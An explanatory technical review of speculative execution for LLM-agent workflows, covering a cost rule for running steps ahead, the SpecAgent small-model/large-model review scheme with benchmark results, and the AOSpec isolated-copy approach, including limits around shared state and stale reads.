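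Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for when to run ahead. Fareed's method starts a step with a predicted input before the previous step has finished, but the same calculation works for a pending check. Let P be the chance that the early work is usable, V the value of the time saved and S the cost of the early work. The expected gain is

PV − (1 − P)S

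The system runs ahead if this is at least (1 − α)S, where α is a setting between 0 (saving money matters most) and 1 (saving time matters most).

Suppose the early work costs $0.03 and running ahead saves 12 seconds for an analyst who costs $100 an hour, so V is about $0.33. The system should run ahead if P is at least 17% when α is 0, or at least 8% when α is 1. Running ahead would clearly be worthwhile with a verifier that leaves 60% of results unchanged, but if the verifier left only 10% unchanged, α would have to be at least about 0.8. Fareed tested the rule only with synthetic numbers, so its savings in practice are unknown.

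The rule doesn't apply to every action, because S covers only wasted computation. Fareed allows the system to run a step ahead only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The step has no side effects, as with a search.
- Repeating the step with the right input overwrites the wrong result, so only one result remains.
- The system holds back the step's effects until the check passes, as with an e-mail in an outbox.

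Other actions must wait, no matter how large the expected gain is. But the condition about overwriting is too weak for shared state. If agent B writes a stock of 20 and corrects it to 10 a few seconds later, the final record is right, but a sales agent may have used the wrong figure before the correction. A write that other agents can see should therefore meet one of the other two conditions.

SpecAgent, a system that Wang, Liu and colleagues present in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), separates reads from writes. A small language model works on the task and runs searches and lookups immediately. When it tries to change something, the software holds that action. A much larger model then reviews the steps since the last checkpoint in one pass, keeps those before the first mistake and corrects the mistake. If the small model has only read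 data for a set number of steps, the system accepts those steps without a review.

Wang and colleagues argue that an earlier check would waste the large model's effort on steps the system can still undo, while a later one would come too late. They compared SpecAgent with each model working alone on simulated customer-service tasks:

| Tasks | Method | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
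| Airline | Small model alone | 80.0% | 70 s |
| Airline | Large model alone | 86.0% | 305 s |
| Airline | SpecAgent | 86.0% | 126 s |
| Shop | Small model alone | 80.4% | 46 s |
| Shop | Large model alone | 88.6% | 162 s |
| Shop | SpecAgent | 87.7% | 88 s |

On the airline tasks, SpecAgent solved as many tasks as the large model and took 41% as long. This is good evidence that a system can review every change without slowing the whole job down. But it doesn't show how much time the late review saved, because the small model also writes each step faster. Total computation rose by about 30%.

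SpecAgent did less well on AutomationBench, a set of long business workflows scored by the final state of the records. The small model completed 6.8% of the workflows and the large one 15.2%, and SpecAgent closed only 44% of that gap. Approving each change before it happens doesn't guarantee a correct final state.

SpecAgent's reads are harmless because they change nothing, but in a pipeline they can become stale. If another agent allocates stock while the large model is reviewing a held write, it may approve the write based on an old stock figure, so the write would also need a commit guard.

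*AOSpec* (2026) describes software that predicts an agent's next action and runs it early in an isolated copy of the environment. The software keeps the result only if the agent then chooses exactly that action and the real environment still has the same version number as when the software copied it. The time saved can't exceed the head start, so starting a ten-second action six seconds early saves at most six seconds.

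*AOSpec* discards all unused copies whenever any change commits, so it doesn't have to work out which changes matter. This is safe, but it has the same weakness as a guard that checks for any change in the system. If sixteen agents were writing to the same environment, nearly every copy could be out of date before its agent needed it, and running ahead would save little time.
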